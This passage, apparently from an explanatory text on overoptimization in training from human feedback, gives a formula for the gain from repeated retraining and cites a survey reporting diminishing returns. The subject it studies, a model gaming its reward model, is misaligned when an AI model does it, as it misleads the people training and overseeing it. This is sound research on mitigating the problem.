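The gain from updating is βd log k, so going from one stage to two adds 0.69βd, and adding that much again takes four stages. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that repeated retraining with new human feedback slows overoptimization, with smaller gains each time. The formula cannot hold for an unlimited number of stages, and it applies only if people can still recognize the faults in the new answers they compare.
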